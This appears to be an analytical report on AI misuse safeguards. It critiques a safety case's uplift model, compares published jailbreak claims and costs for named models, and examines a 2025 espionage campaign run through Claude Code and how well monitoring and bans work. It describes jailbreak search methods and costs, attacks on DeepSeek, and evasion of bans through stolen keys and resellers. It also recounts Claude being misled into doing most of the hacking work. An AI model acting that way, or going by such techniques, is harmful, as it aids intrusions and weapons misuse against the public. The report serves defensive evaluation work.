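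Risk rises slowly after safeguards fail because attacks take time. In the illustration, an attacker spends 12 weeks on an attempt, and the safeguards double the time each request takes until they fail in week six. The attacker's chance of success is 3% at that point and 9% by the end. The final figure would have been 6% if the safeguards had held and 12% if they had never existed.

The same numbers give the uplift from all attempts that end at a given time after the failure.

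| Weeks since the safeguards failed | Uplift |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0282*aD* |
| 4 | 0.0482*aD* |
| 8 | 0.0582*aD* |
| 13 | 0.0687*aD* |
| 26 | 0.0752*aD* |

Whether one month is soon enough depends on how far below the threshold the developer starts. With a threshold of 0.05*aD*, a developer that took four weeks to fix the safeguards would just avoid crossing it, but only if it noticed the failure on the first day. With a threshold of 0.04*aD*, it would have less than three weeks. It would have the three months of the published simulation only if the threshold were about 2.4 times the uplift at launch. A developer that releases a model with its estimated risk just under the threshold cannot use this argument.

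The paper is also inconsistent about when the month begins. In one version of C2.1, it begins when the developer sees the risk rising towards the threshold, and in another, when the risk is already above the threshold. Only the earlier start keeps the risk below the threshold. In either version, a private jailbreak that neither the red team nor the monitoring has found would not start the month. The simulation also keeps the number of attempts constant, although a widely publicised jailbreak could encourage people to try who otherwise would not have.

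### Guessed inputs

Most of the inputs are expert judgements, and a recent trial shows how wrong those can be. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet. The rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off, so the trial comes close to measuring p_none and p_pre at eight weeks. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed the three core tasks, compared with 5.2% in the group with AI models.

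*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, collected predictions of the trial's results from 77 people before the results came out. The median predictions were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the group with AI models. A developer that put these medians into the formula would get an uplift of 0.15*aD* for an eight-week attempt, whereas the trial's own averages give slightly less than zero. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with median predictions of 30% and 40%. Forecasters with a good general record came closest, although the groups were small.

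The trial does not show that the uplift was zero. So few people finished that its results are compatible with the AI models multiplying the success rate by anything from 0.24 to 2.62, and the top of that range would mean a success rate of about 17%. People with AI models also got further through most of the individual steps. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones are far more capable. Experiments on computers have found a much larger uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet. A developer could therefore defend anything from a negligible uplift to a large one by choosing which experiment to rely on. Laboratory results are the better guide to p_pre for a biological weapon, because the attacker has to physically make the weapon, but a developer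 would need them from tests of its current model.

The numbers for *a* and *D* are even less certain. Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters for the probability that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, although it narrowed after the forecasters saw the trial's results and each other's predictions.

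Clymer and colleagues accept that theirs is "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think that an uncertain model is usually more helpful than none. They recommend choosing cautious values, but warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies for no reason. This is a good defence of using the formula to compare two sets of safeguards, because *a* and *D* cancel out. In the illustration, doubling the attacker's time removes 62.5% of the uplift whether there is one attempt a year or a thousand. But *a* and *D* do not cancel when the developer compares the uplift with a fixed threshold, and the decision to release the model depends on that comparison.

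The formula also holds *a* and *D* constant, so the assistant can affect only an attacker's chance of success. That assumption is doubtful for hacking. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks in which AI could also change the number of attackers, how often each one attacks and how much damage each successful attack does. All of these contributed to the added risk, and none dominated. In the illustration, if the guarded assistant also led to 50% more attempts, the uplift would be 0.0517*aD* instead of 0.0282*aD*. The nine cybersecurity experts who gave estimates for one of the models disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

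The developer also has to choose what to count as the world without the assistant. Timm and colleagues point out that someone stopped by one model's safeguards could look for another model, and the jailbreaks they found for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would be well within a novice's budget. If such models already raise p_none from 0.002*t* to 0.008*t*, releasing an unguarded assistant adds only a quarter as much risk as before, and releasing the guarded one adds nothing. The calculation would be correct, but every developer could use it to excuse weak safeguards by pointing to the others. A developer should therefore report the uplift both with and without rival models in the baseline.

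Experts have also estimated the effect of safeguards. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. With protection against jailbreaks and a legal duty on DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%. That would remove almost 90% of the added risk, but the experts judged the two measures together. A developer therefore cannot credit the whole reduction to its own safeguards, particularly where no such law exists.

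### Harms that need few requests

The argument works best for a long project with many questions. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to make when a small number of requests can cause significant harm. They assume that a novice makes a fixed number of requests a day and gains nothing from making more. This assumption leaves out the novice Anthropic worried about with Claude Opus 4, who gets a good plan from the model and then works alone. That novice would still have the plan whether the jailbreak was closed after a month or after a day.

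The argument is weaker still for hacking, because an attack may be over before the developer responds. The AI Security Institute built a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, which it estimates would take human experts 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. In later tests by the institute, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. A real company may be harder to attack than a simulated one, but 20 hours is well short of the two weeks that count as an attempt in the safety case. An attacker who spent six hours on a jailbreak, as the institute's expert did with GPT-5.5, would still save time if the model then did 20 hours of expert work.

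Clymer and colleagues leave such fast attacks as an open problem. For fields like hacking, where there are too many routes to harm to test them all, they suggest the developer could test harmful tasks that are especially easy or especially close to harmless work. If the red team can't get help with those, it probably can't get help with the rest.

Alfano and colleagues later built a small classifier to catch attacks as they happen. Like Anthropic's probe, it reads the model's internal activity. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages in long hacking tasks, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model that read the text. When they replayed earlier attacks on Beam, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%.

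These figures probably overstate the protection a public service would get. The replayed attackers could not adapt to the classifier, and Alfano and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged it by the end of the answer, when some harmful content might already have reached the user. They also allowed the classifier to flag up to 5% of a set of difficult but harmless conversations, while Anthropic's newest system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The two rates are not directly comparable because difficult conversations should trigger more flags, but a security company whose normal work looks like those conversations would notice a 5% rate. For fast attacks, a safety case would need to replace the one-month response with evidence that the system stops the attack in time, at a false-positive rate that customers will accept.

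### Unrepresentative red teams

Several of the test's rules deliberately favour the red team. As in Anthropic's demonstration, a grader tells red-teamers how good each answer is. They can also start with the easiest requests, whereas a novice has to ask questions in the order they come up in the project.

The weak point is the claim that red-teamers are more competent *on average* than novices. After a broad release, the risk may depend on the most skilled person willing to share a jailbreak, who may have no wish to build a weapon. Suppose 49 red-teamers find nothing in 100 hours and one finds a universal jailbreak in 10. A curve combining their results would suggest that evasion takes almost everyone a lot of effort, but once the method is public, anyone can use it easily. The formula treats attempts as independent, but a shared jailbreak raises every attempt's chance of success at once.

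Clymer and colleagues rely on continued testing to deal with this, which should work for jailbreaks that are public or on sale, since their red team can look for them and buy them. For other jailbreaks, the developer could recalculate the uplift using only the best red-teamer's curve, as if that person's method were already public. In the illustration, this could mean planning for 0.0652*aD* instead of 0.0282*aD*. A developer whose model stays below the threshold on both calculations has a much stronger case, because the case no longer depends on the red team being representative.

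### The risk of a paper exercise

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering, object that AI researchers' safety cases concentrate on deployment, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development. A case that begins with a finished product can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the company already wanted to do. The misuse case addresses part of this objection, since testing continues while the assistant is in use. But the developer still doesn't have to explain why it trained the model on the relevant biology, or whether it could have left some of that material out.

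A post on the Redwood Research blog raises the concern that writing a safety case could make researchers worse at noticing that a model is unsafe, because it puts them in the position of arguing that it is safe. One reader replied that calling the document a risk report instead would not give its writers much more reason to discuss extreme dangers. The reader is probably right that the label matters little, because the incentive comes from who employs the writers and what happens if they conclude that the model should not be released.

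Feakins and colleagues also criticise another AI safety case for placing evidence directly under a claim without explaining why it supports the claim. The misuse case has the same fault in several places, where the only support for a claim is "expert assessment". An outside reviewer can't dispute a judgement without knowing the reasons for it. Developers could fix this by publishing each expert's estimates and reasoning before the tests begin, with names removed if necessary. Reviewers could then check the estimates against later trials, as Parry and colleagues did, and give less weight to experts whose predictions had been badly wrong.

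## How soon and how cheaply released models have been jailbroken

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues gives a developer a month to respond to a failing safeguard. Whether a month is enough depends partly on how often safeguards fail after a model's release, and public reports of jailbreaks are the obvious evidence. In March 2023, Alex Polyakov, head of the security company Adversa AI, took a couple of hours to get the newly released GPT-4 to write phishing emails and hateful remarks. People have claimed similar jailbreaks of many later models within days of release.

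| Model and release | First prominent claim | Claimant | What the jailbreak unlocked | Outside confirmation | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Two days after release | NeuralTrust, a security company | Instructions for firebombs, methamphetamine and a toxin, in 30% to 67% of attempts | None known | None known |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | About a day after release | NeuralTrust and SPLX, another security company | Instructions for firebombs and other bombs | Two companies, using different methods | OpenAI fixed weaknesses that FAR.AI had found |
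| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Within weeks | Aim Intelligence, a South Korean start-up | Instructions for making the smallpox virus | None known | None known |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, spring 2026 | By 11 May | FAR.AI | Nearly all requests about weapons, hacking and terrorism | None known, but FAR.AI published success rates | None known |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Within 48 hours | Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher | Cyberattack manuals and chemical processes | Disputed | Anthropic said its classifiers still worked |
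| GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | Before broad release | AI Security Institute | Malicious hacking, including long exploit-development tasks | OpenAI published the finding | OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | None widely reported | | | | |

The three claims from 2025 came from companies that sell AI security services and benefit from the publicity. The claims may still be true, but nobody outside those companies seems to have checked how accurate or useful the models' answers were. Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) reported the Fable 5 claim, which Anthropic disputed. Anthropic says the US government directive that led to the model's suspension in June 2026 followed a different report, by Amazon researchers.

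Jailbreak claims against the flagship models of autumn 2026 are harder to find. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, describes Astra as more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, and no outside claim to the contrary seems to have drawn much attention. The same goes for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Better safeguards would explain this, but researchers may also have lost interest in announcing jailbreaks or be keeping them for private bounties.

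### Why time to the first claim is a poor measure

The times in the table, such as two days for Grok 4 and one for GPT-5, are hard to compare because the claims are about very different things. Instructions for a firebomb are easy to find without AI, while help developing a working exploit may not be. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, a review by FAR.AI of its own work, reports that GPT-5's safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse were stronger than those of OpenAI's earlier o3. A model can therefore be jailbroken into giving firebomb instructions on its first day and still have stronger safeguards than its predecessor against the most serious misuse.

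Researchers and developers also define "jailbreak" differently. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* notes that researchers often count any method that produces restricted output, even inconsistently. By that definition almost every model will fail quickly, so the date of the first failure does little to distinguish good systems from bad ones.

The number of working jailbreaks distinguishes models better than the time to the first one. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines*, 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, tested three generations of Anthropic's models against catalogues of known attacks. It found 130 working jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.7, 91 in Opus 4.8 and 11 in Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum, because the model's suspension cut the testing short. Even so, Fable 5 looks far stronger than its predecessors. Readers could not have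 guessed this from the one jailbreak that made headlines, which took under 48 hours.

A model's popularity also affects how soon it is jailbroken. If every attacker has the same small chance of success per hour, a model that 1,000 people attack on launch day will be jailbroken on average ten times sooner than an equally strong one that 100 people attack. Famous models therefore look weaker than equally strong obscure ones. For GPT-5.6, the first jailbreak was found before launch, because the AI Security Institute had early access. *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on the model's system card, adds that only customers approved by the White House could use it at first, so it is unclear which day to count from.

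Some failures take a long time to become public. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about poisons after a model upgrade in summer 2025. Biology experts judged some of the answers "dangerously accurate". A record of jailbreaks compiled that autumn would have missed this, and the users may not have needed a jailbreak. Criminals have even less reason to publish. Most of the record comes from people who wanted attention, so it can show that a model was vulnerable by a certain date but not that it was safe until then.

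The first claim also doesn't show how long a method keeps working. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report, a security researcher told Anthropic about two methods that worked on Claude, and the company marked them as resolved. Months later, he tried one of them again with the same prompts and says it still worked. If he is right, a developer's statement that it has fixed a jailbreak needs checking as much as the original claim does. For a safety case, how long a method stays usable matters more than when it was first announced, because an attacker can continue a project for as long as the method works.

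### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

A fairer comparison uses the same attacks and the same definition of success for every model. Timm and colleagues did this in July 2026 with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 designed by one experienced red-teamer. They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests are for technical details with little legitimate use, and the other half openly state a harmful purpose.

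Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept it if it worked on at least four. They tried the remaining attacks on another 24 requests, again kept those that worked on at least half, and then ran these on the full 72. They counted an attack as universal in a domain if it worked on three quarters of that domain's requests.

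| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost per find, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Per attack, the expert did about 12 times as well as chance against Grok and 26 times as well against Gemini, without tailoring the attacks to either model. The prices of $58 and $278 are for random search, so an experienced attacker would probably spend less on queries. They also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. For someone who would have to build it, the figures are useful for comparing models but not for estimating their total cost.

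The average cost is simply the money spent on queries divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Since an attacker needs only one, Timm and colleagues also estimate how much he would spend before finding it:

cost = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × *n* × *d*

Here *c* is the price of one query and *s* is the share of attacks that pass a quick screen on eight requests. Confirming that an attack is reliable takes 103 requests, including those eight. The attacker tries an average of *n* attacks for each one confirmed, and *d* corrects for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick count as one weakness. With invented values of 2 cents per query, 10% of attacks passing the screen, one in 50 confirmed and a correction of 3, each attack takes an average of 17.5 queries, or 35 cents, and the expected cost is $52.50.

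By this estimate, breaking Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206 in the four domains where it failed, and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro costs between $307 and $581. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives cyber as Grok's cheapest domain, at $24, but in the more elaborate estimate cyber is the most expensive of the four, at $206, so the exact prices deserve little weight. The ranking of the models is more reliable, because it stayed the same however the researchers varied their assumptions. It also agrees with the security ranking in F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026), research from a security vendor, where Fable 5 entered at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

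The $14,000 minimum for the two strongest models follows the same reasoning as the 3/*N* rule for bug bounties. Timm and colleagues assign this minimum whenever they found no jailbreak, so it reflects the size of their search rather than how well each model is defended. The cost of finding a jailbreak by this method could be $15,000 or $1 million.

Jailbreaking with other methods could cost much less. The AI Security Institute's experts often found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 within hours. If that took ten hours at $200 an hour, the labour would cost $2,000. The institute's experts had special access and tried long agent tasks as well, whereas FAR.AI tested only chat answers. But FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which it says can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. Constantin describes how researchers at Cisco got information about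 biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, with success rates as high as 88%. That information may have been less useful than what FAR.AI's graders required. Still, FAR.AI's zeros are not evidence that the models would withstand new attacks.

### The result for biology

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, including the two weak ones. FAR.AI also announced that a $58 attack got harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain, which is hard to reconcile with the full report unless the biology answers fell short of the pass mark. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal in biology against the earlier Grok 4.3 and none were against Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other domains.

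This result is less certain because the automated grader undercounts successful jailbreaks. When Timm and colleagues compared its ratings with human judgements on 600 answers, it rarely rated a harmless answer as harmful, but it missed a third of the successful jailbreaks in biology. If it missed the same share of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would be scored as succeeding on only 48 (67%) and would not count as universal. The misses are probably not that uniform, because the grader also missed 27% of successes in explosives and still identified universal jailbreaks there. Grok's and Gemini's biology safeguards are therefore probably better than their other safeguards, but a developer or regulator should have people regrade the attacks that came close to being universal before concluding that the biology safeguards hold.

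### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the comparison with open weights

FAR.AI had tested a fifth model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in May 2026. It is a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that the model refused every harmful request when they asked directly, but that three simple attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain tested. The domains covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

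| Attack | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak written for the previous model | 15 minutes | 100% |
| New attack | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| New attack using an extra feature of the service | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The public jailbreak is the most damning of these because it had already circulated on social media as an attack on an earlier DeepSeek model and worked unchanged on the new one. Rerunning old attacks before release would have caught it. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, whereas Anthropic found that some jailbreaks made Claude Opus 4 less accurate.

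The test shows that DeepSeek had not protected its own service well, which is a separate problem from releasing the weights. The researchers attacked the model through that service, where the company could have added classifiers, blocked the known jailbreak and banned accounts, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Struppek and colleagues connect the failure to open weights, since a developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the attack worked on DeepSeek's own service.

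An attacker who has a model's weights may not need a jailbreak. *Illusory Safety* (2025), an earlier report from FAR.AI, describes how further training can make an open model comply with harmful requests. The same weakness affected closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that customers could fine-tune (train further on their own data). A company that offers fine-tuning can still inspect the training data, watch how customers use the result and withdraw the service, but someone running downloaded weights faces none of these checks. A developer can also try to fix a jailbreak on its own servers before attackers make much use of it, but it can't fix copies that others have downloaded. The evidence for releasing open weights therefore has to come from the model's lack of dangerous abilities, or from a judgement that society can cope with those abilities in anyone's hands.

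### The proposed minimum standard

FAR.AI used its comparison to propose a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, a developer should deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily discovered attack from a defined set can reliably get a model to help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. Two of the four flagship models tested did not meet the standard.

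Timm and colleagues recommend several ways to meet the standard, including monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity, filtering requests and answers independently, and testing attacks in combination instead of one at a time. Rival companies already use such defences in public products and have described them openly, so a developer that fails can't easily claim that nobody knows how to do better.

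FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing. It suits both purposes, but meeting it is not a reason to release a model. The standard covers only fixed attacks, mostly adapted from public ones, and developers can train against those. FAR.AI also shared its unredacted report with the companies before publication, which was responsible but makes repeating the same test less informative. For the standard to stay useful, testers would need to keep some attacks private and replace them regularly. The standard also depends on the best companies' defences, so if those were all weak, meeting it would mean little.

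### Pliny's withheld method

In July 2026, the month of FAR.AI's comparison, Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a jailbreak that worked on all the flagship models, but withheld the method. Both this claim and FAR.AI's results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could be right, though they seem to conflict, because FAR.AI searched a large space of mostly familiar attacks and a new method could lie outside it. The AI Security Institute's success against GPT-5.6 makes the claim more plausible for at least that model.

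Nobody seems to have publicly confirmed Pliny's claim since. Pliny's record of publishing jailbreaks is a reason to take it seriously, but without the method or results, outsiders can't tell whether the jailbreak unlocks nearly everything in a dangerous domain or just some restricted answers on each model. If it works, withholding it was reasonable, because publication would have given it to everyone at once. But the developers can't fix the weakness unless Pliny tells them the method privately.

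A trusted third party, such as the AI Security Institute, could test such a claim without making the method public. It could choose new harmful requests, supervise the researcher running the method on them, and publish only the success rate, the time taken and the versions tested. Until a test like this is done, the claim is too vague to put a number on in a risk estimate, but it is plausible enough that a developer should search harder for jailbreaks.

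### Whether the weakest model sets the risk

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the security of the whole ecosystem depends greatly on the weakest frontier models attackers can access, because an attacker refused by one model can try another. If a terrorist can jailbreak Grok 4.5 for $58, it may seem pointless for Anthropic to spend millions on Fable 5's classifiers and annoy biologists with false positives.

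There is good evidence that alternatives exist for some kinds of help. After Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities, Anthropic tested other models and found that many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, because the US government had restricted Fable 5 after learning of the Amazon report. The comparison is still the right kind of evidence, because it gave the alternatives the same task.

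Attackers can sometimes use another model without jailbreaking it. Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics* reports that an updated version of DeepSeek's model refused none of 840 security tasks involving real software vulnerabilities, and that its cost per success was half that of the highest-scoring model in the test. Fireworks AI sells access to the DeepSeek model, and defenders also need to do this kind of work. Still, a criminal who can use a model like this has little reason to spend a day trying to jailbreak Fable 5.

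F5 Labs (2026) found a similar mismatch between ability and protection. In its July 2026 rankings, the latest flagships' average performance ranged from roughly 38% to 53%, while their security scores ranged from 93 for Claude Sonnet 5 down to 16 for Grok 4.3. Some open models were highly capable but had almost no protection. An attacker would give up little ability by picking one of the poorly defended models.

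The argument fails where the best model can do something that the alternatives can't. In the earlier illustration of uplift, a rival model raised an attacker's chance of success by 0.8 percentage points a week, so releasing an unguarded assistant that raised it by 1 point added only 0.2 points. If a new model raised it by 3 points, releasing it unguarded would add 2.2 points, or 11 times as much, even with the rival still available. A weaker model that is cheap to jailbreak but finds only easy flaws is no substitute for one like Astra that can break into well-protected systems.

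Two models with similar average scores on general tests may not be equally useful for a particular crime. A developer that wants to rely on the weakest-model argument should therefore jailbreak the alternative, set it the same harmful tasks and show, for each domain, that it does about as well as the developer's own model. In FAR.AI's results, an attacker has cheap options among the closed models for hacking or chemistry, but not clearly for biology. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered requests about biological weapons, but Struppek and colleagues did not show that its answers would help a novice as much as those of the best closed models.

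Attackers also don't have perfect information. Many people who misuse AI probably use whatever model they already have an account for, and some will give up after a few refusals. According to FAR.AI's announcement, an attacker may lose interest or attract the attention of security staff before finding a vulnerable model. A novice may also be unable to tell whether an unfamiliar model's answers are any good. Each well-defended model makes the search for a vulnerable one a little longer, though published rankings of the weakest models shorten it.

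The argument has a further problem when every developer uses it. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models, none has safeguards, and attackers will use any of them. If one or two of the companies add perfect safeguards, the risk stays the same because attackers can still use an unguarded model. The risk from the models disappears only when the third company does the same. Each of the first two can truthfully say that its own safeguards made no difference, but the third company's safeguards would achieve nothing without theirs, which is the best reason for a common standard.

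A standard of this kind can't undo the release of open weights. Once an open model has a dangerous ability, safeguards on closed models protect against it only to the extent that attackers fail to find or run the open model. Until then, those safeguards provide the adaptation buffer that the AI Security Institute describes, which lasts roughly as long as open models lag behind closed ones. A company that expects its safeguards to give defenders six months to repair their systems would have to revisit its argument for release if an open model caught up in three months.

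## The 2025 espionage campaign through Claude Code: what monitoring can show

Spies keep their jailbreaks secret, so a developer usually learns about them from its own monitoring or from a tip. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its tool for programming and other long computer tasks, to break into company and government networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The report is one of the most detailed public accounts of capable attackers getting past safeguards before monitoring caught them.

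### The campaign and the response

The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. The attackers got Claude to cooperate by misleading it about who they were and what the work was for. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

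Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them, warning affected organisations and working with the authorities. It then improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It published its findings in November, two months after detecting the campaign.

The next day, Anthropic corrected its public summary, which had said that Claude made thousands of requests per second. In fact, Claude had made thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. Outsiders had little chance of catching such an error. The full report names no victims and gives no technical traces, such as server addresses, that other defenders could look for in their own records.

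Anthropic's next threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), met the same objection when it came out in September 2026. The National (2026) quoted a user of X who complained that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified". The complaint fits the 2025 report better, because the 2026 report lists domains, addresses or other identifiers for many of its cases, and some of its findings match outside investigations, including one by Microsoft. But even a fully verified account of one campaign would not show how well monitoring works in general.

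### What the case leaves open

To rely on monitoring, a developer needs to know what share of misuse it detects, how long detection takes, how much harm happens in the meantime and how easily a banned user can return.

| Question | What Anthropic published about the 2025 campaign |
|---|---|
| Share of misuse detected | One detected campaign, with no estimate of how many others it missed |
| Delay before detection | A detection date, but no start date |
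| Harm before the bans took effect | About 30 targets, a handful of confirmed intrusions and some stolen data |
| Return of banned users | Nothing |

The attackers broke into several organisations before Anthropic detected the campaign. Anthropic says the "sustained nature" of the attack eventually triggered detection, which suggests that a shorter campaign might have escaped notice.

Even a one-day delay can be too long in cybersecurity. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness in a target and exploit it. In another, it took two to six hours to copy a database and sort the contents. An attacker who did both, one after the other, could finish in three to ten hours. Some of the criminals in the 2026 report were about as fast. One went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

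Monitoring may not be the reason that twenty or more targets had no confirmed breach. Those organisations' own defences or Claude's mistakes may have stopped the attackers, and Anthropic does not say how many attempts its bans interrupted. Bans also could not undo the successful intrusions, and Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams for longer operations.

### How banned users return

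Anthropic's 2026 report has more evidence on whether bans last. In May 2026, the company banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic also banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it says the Chinese company Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities. Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

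Some attackers use stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use the customer's paid account, instead of opening their own accounts. One criminal used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A lone French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Identity checks at sign-up do not stop this, because the key's owner has already passed them.

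Others buy access from illicit resellers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The agency said attackers' costs had fallen largely because hacking frameworks are widely available "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It did not say how many attackers used resellers, which a developer can cut off, and how many used open models, which it can't.

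Resellers also make it hard to tell which customer is doing what. Anthropic found one reseller whose customers, more than a dozen and unrelated to each other, exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer had Claude draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. Banning a reseller's account may stop all its customers for a while, but each can look for another reseller.

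The time a banned user needs to get back in is a more useful measure than the number of bans. Three bans delay a project by six days if each return takes two days, but by only a few minutes if the attacker has spare accounts ready.

### Why a count of bans is not a detection rate

The number of bans depends on both how much misuse there is and how much of it the developer detects. For example, if a developer banned 500 people in one year and 1,000 in the next, the increase could come from more misuse, better detection, or both.

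| | People misusing the model | Share detected | Banned | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 500 |
| Second year, if detection improved | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 0 |
| Second year, if misuse doubled | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Second year, if detection worsened | 4,000 | 25% | 1,000 | 3,000 |

The developer would publish the same figure for the second year in all three cases. Real figures are even harder to interpret because they usually count accounts rather than people. One man in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to produce fake news with Claude, while the reseller's dozen customers could all have been counted as a single account.

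A count of bans doesn't show how long misuse went on before it was caught or how much harm it did. A developer could report how long each banned user had been active, but the average would leave out users it never caught, whose misuse may still be going on. If monitoring mostly detects large, persistent campaigns, the published cases will also be unrepresentative. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse.

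A lack of detected cases is just as ambiguous. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models in the investigations it reported for December 2025 to August 2026. Stronger safeguards may well be part of the reason. A researcher planning risky experiments on bird flu did all the work on two of Anthropic's weakest models because classifiers blocked it on the stronger ones. The Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber abilities and switched to an older Claude model and a rival company's model, which its staff thought had weaker safeguards. But attackers also had limited time to misuse Fable 5, which launched only in June and was suspended for part of the remaining period. The monitoring may also have missed some attackers.

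### Estimating the missed share

A developer can measure detection by planting test accounts. Its staff or contractors open ordinary accounts and carry out realistic misuse against computers the developer owns, without telling the people who run the monitoring. If the monitoring caught 40 of 50 planted accounts, the estimated detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. If the developer had banned 200 real attackers over the same period, it would have missed about 50 more, with a range of about 25 to 100. This works only if the planted accounts behave like real attackers. A developer that copies its test cases from campaigns it has already caught will overestimate its detection rate.

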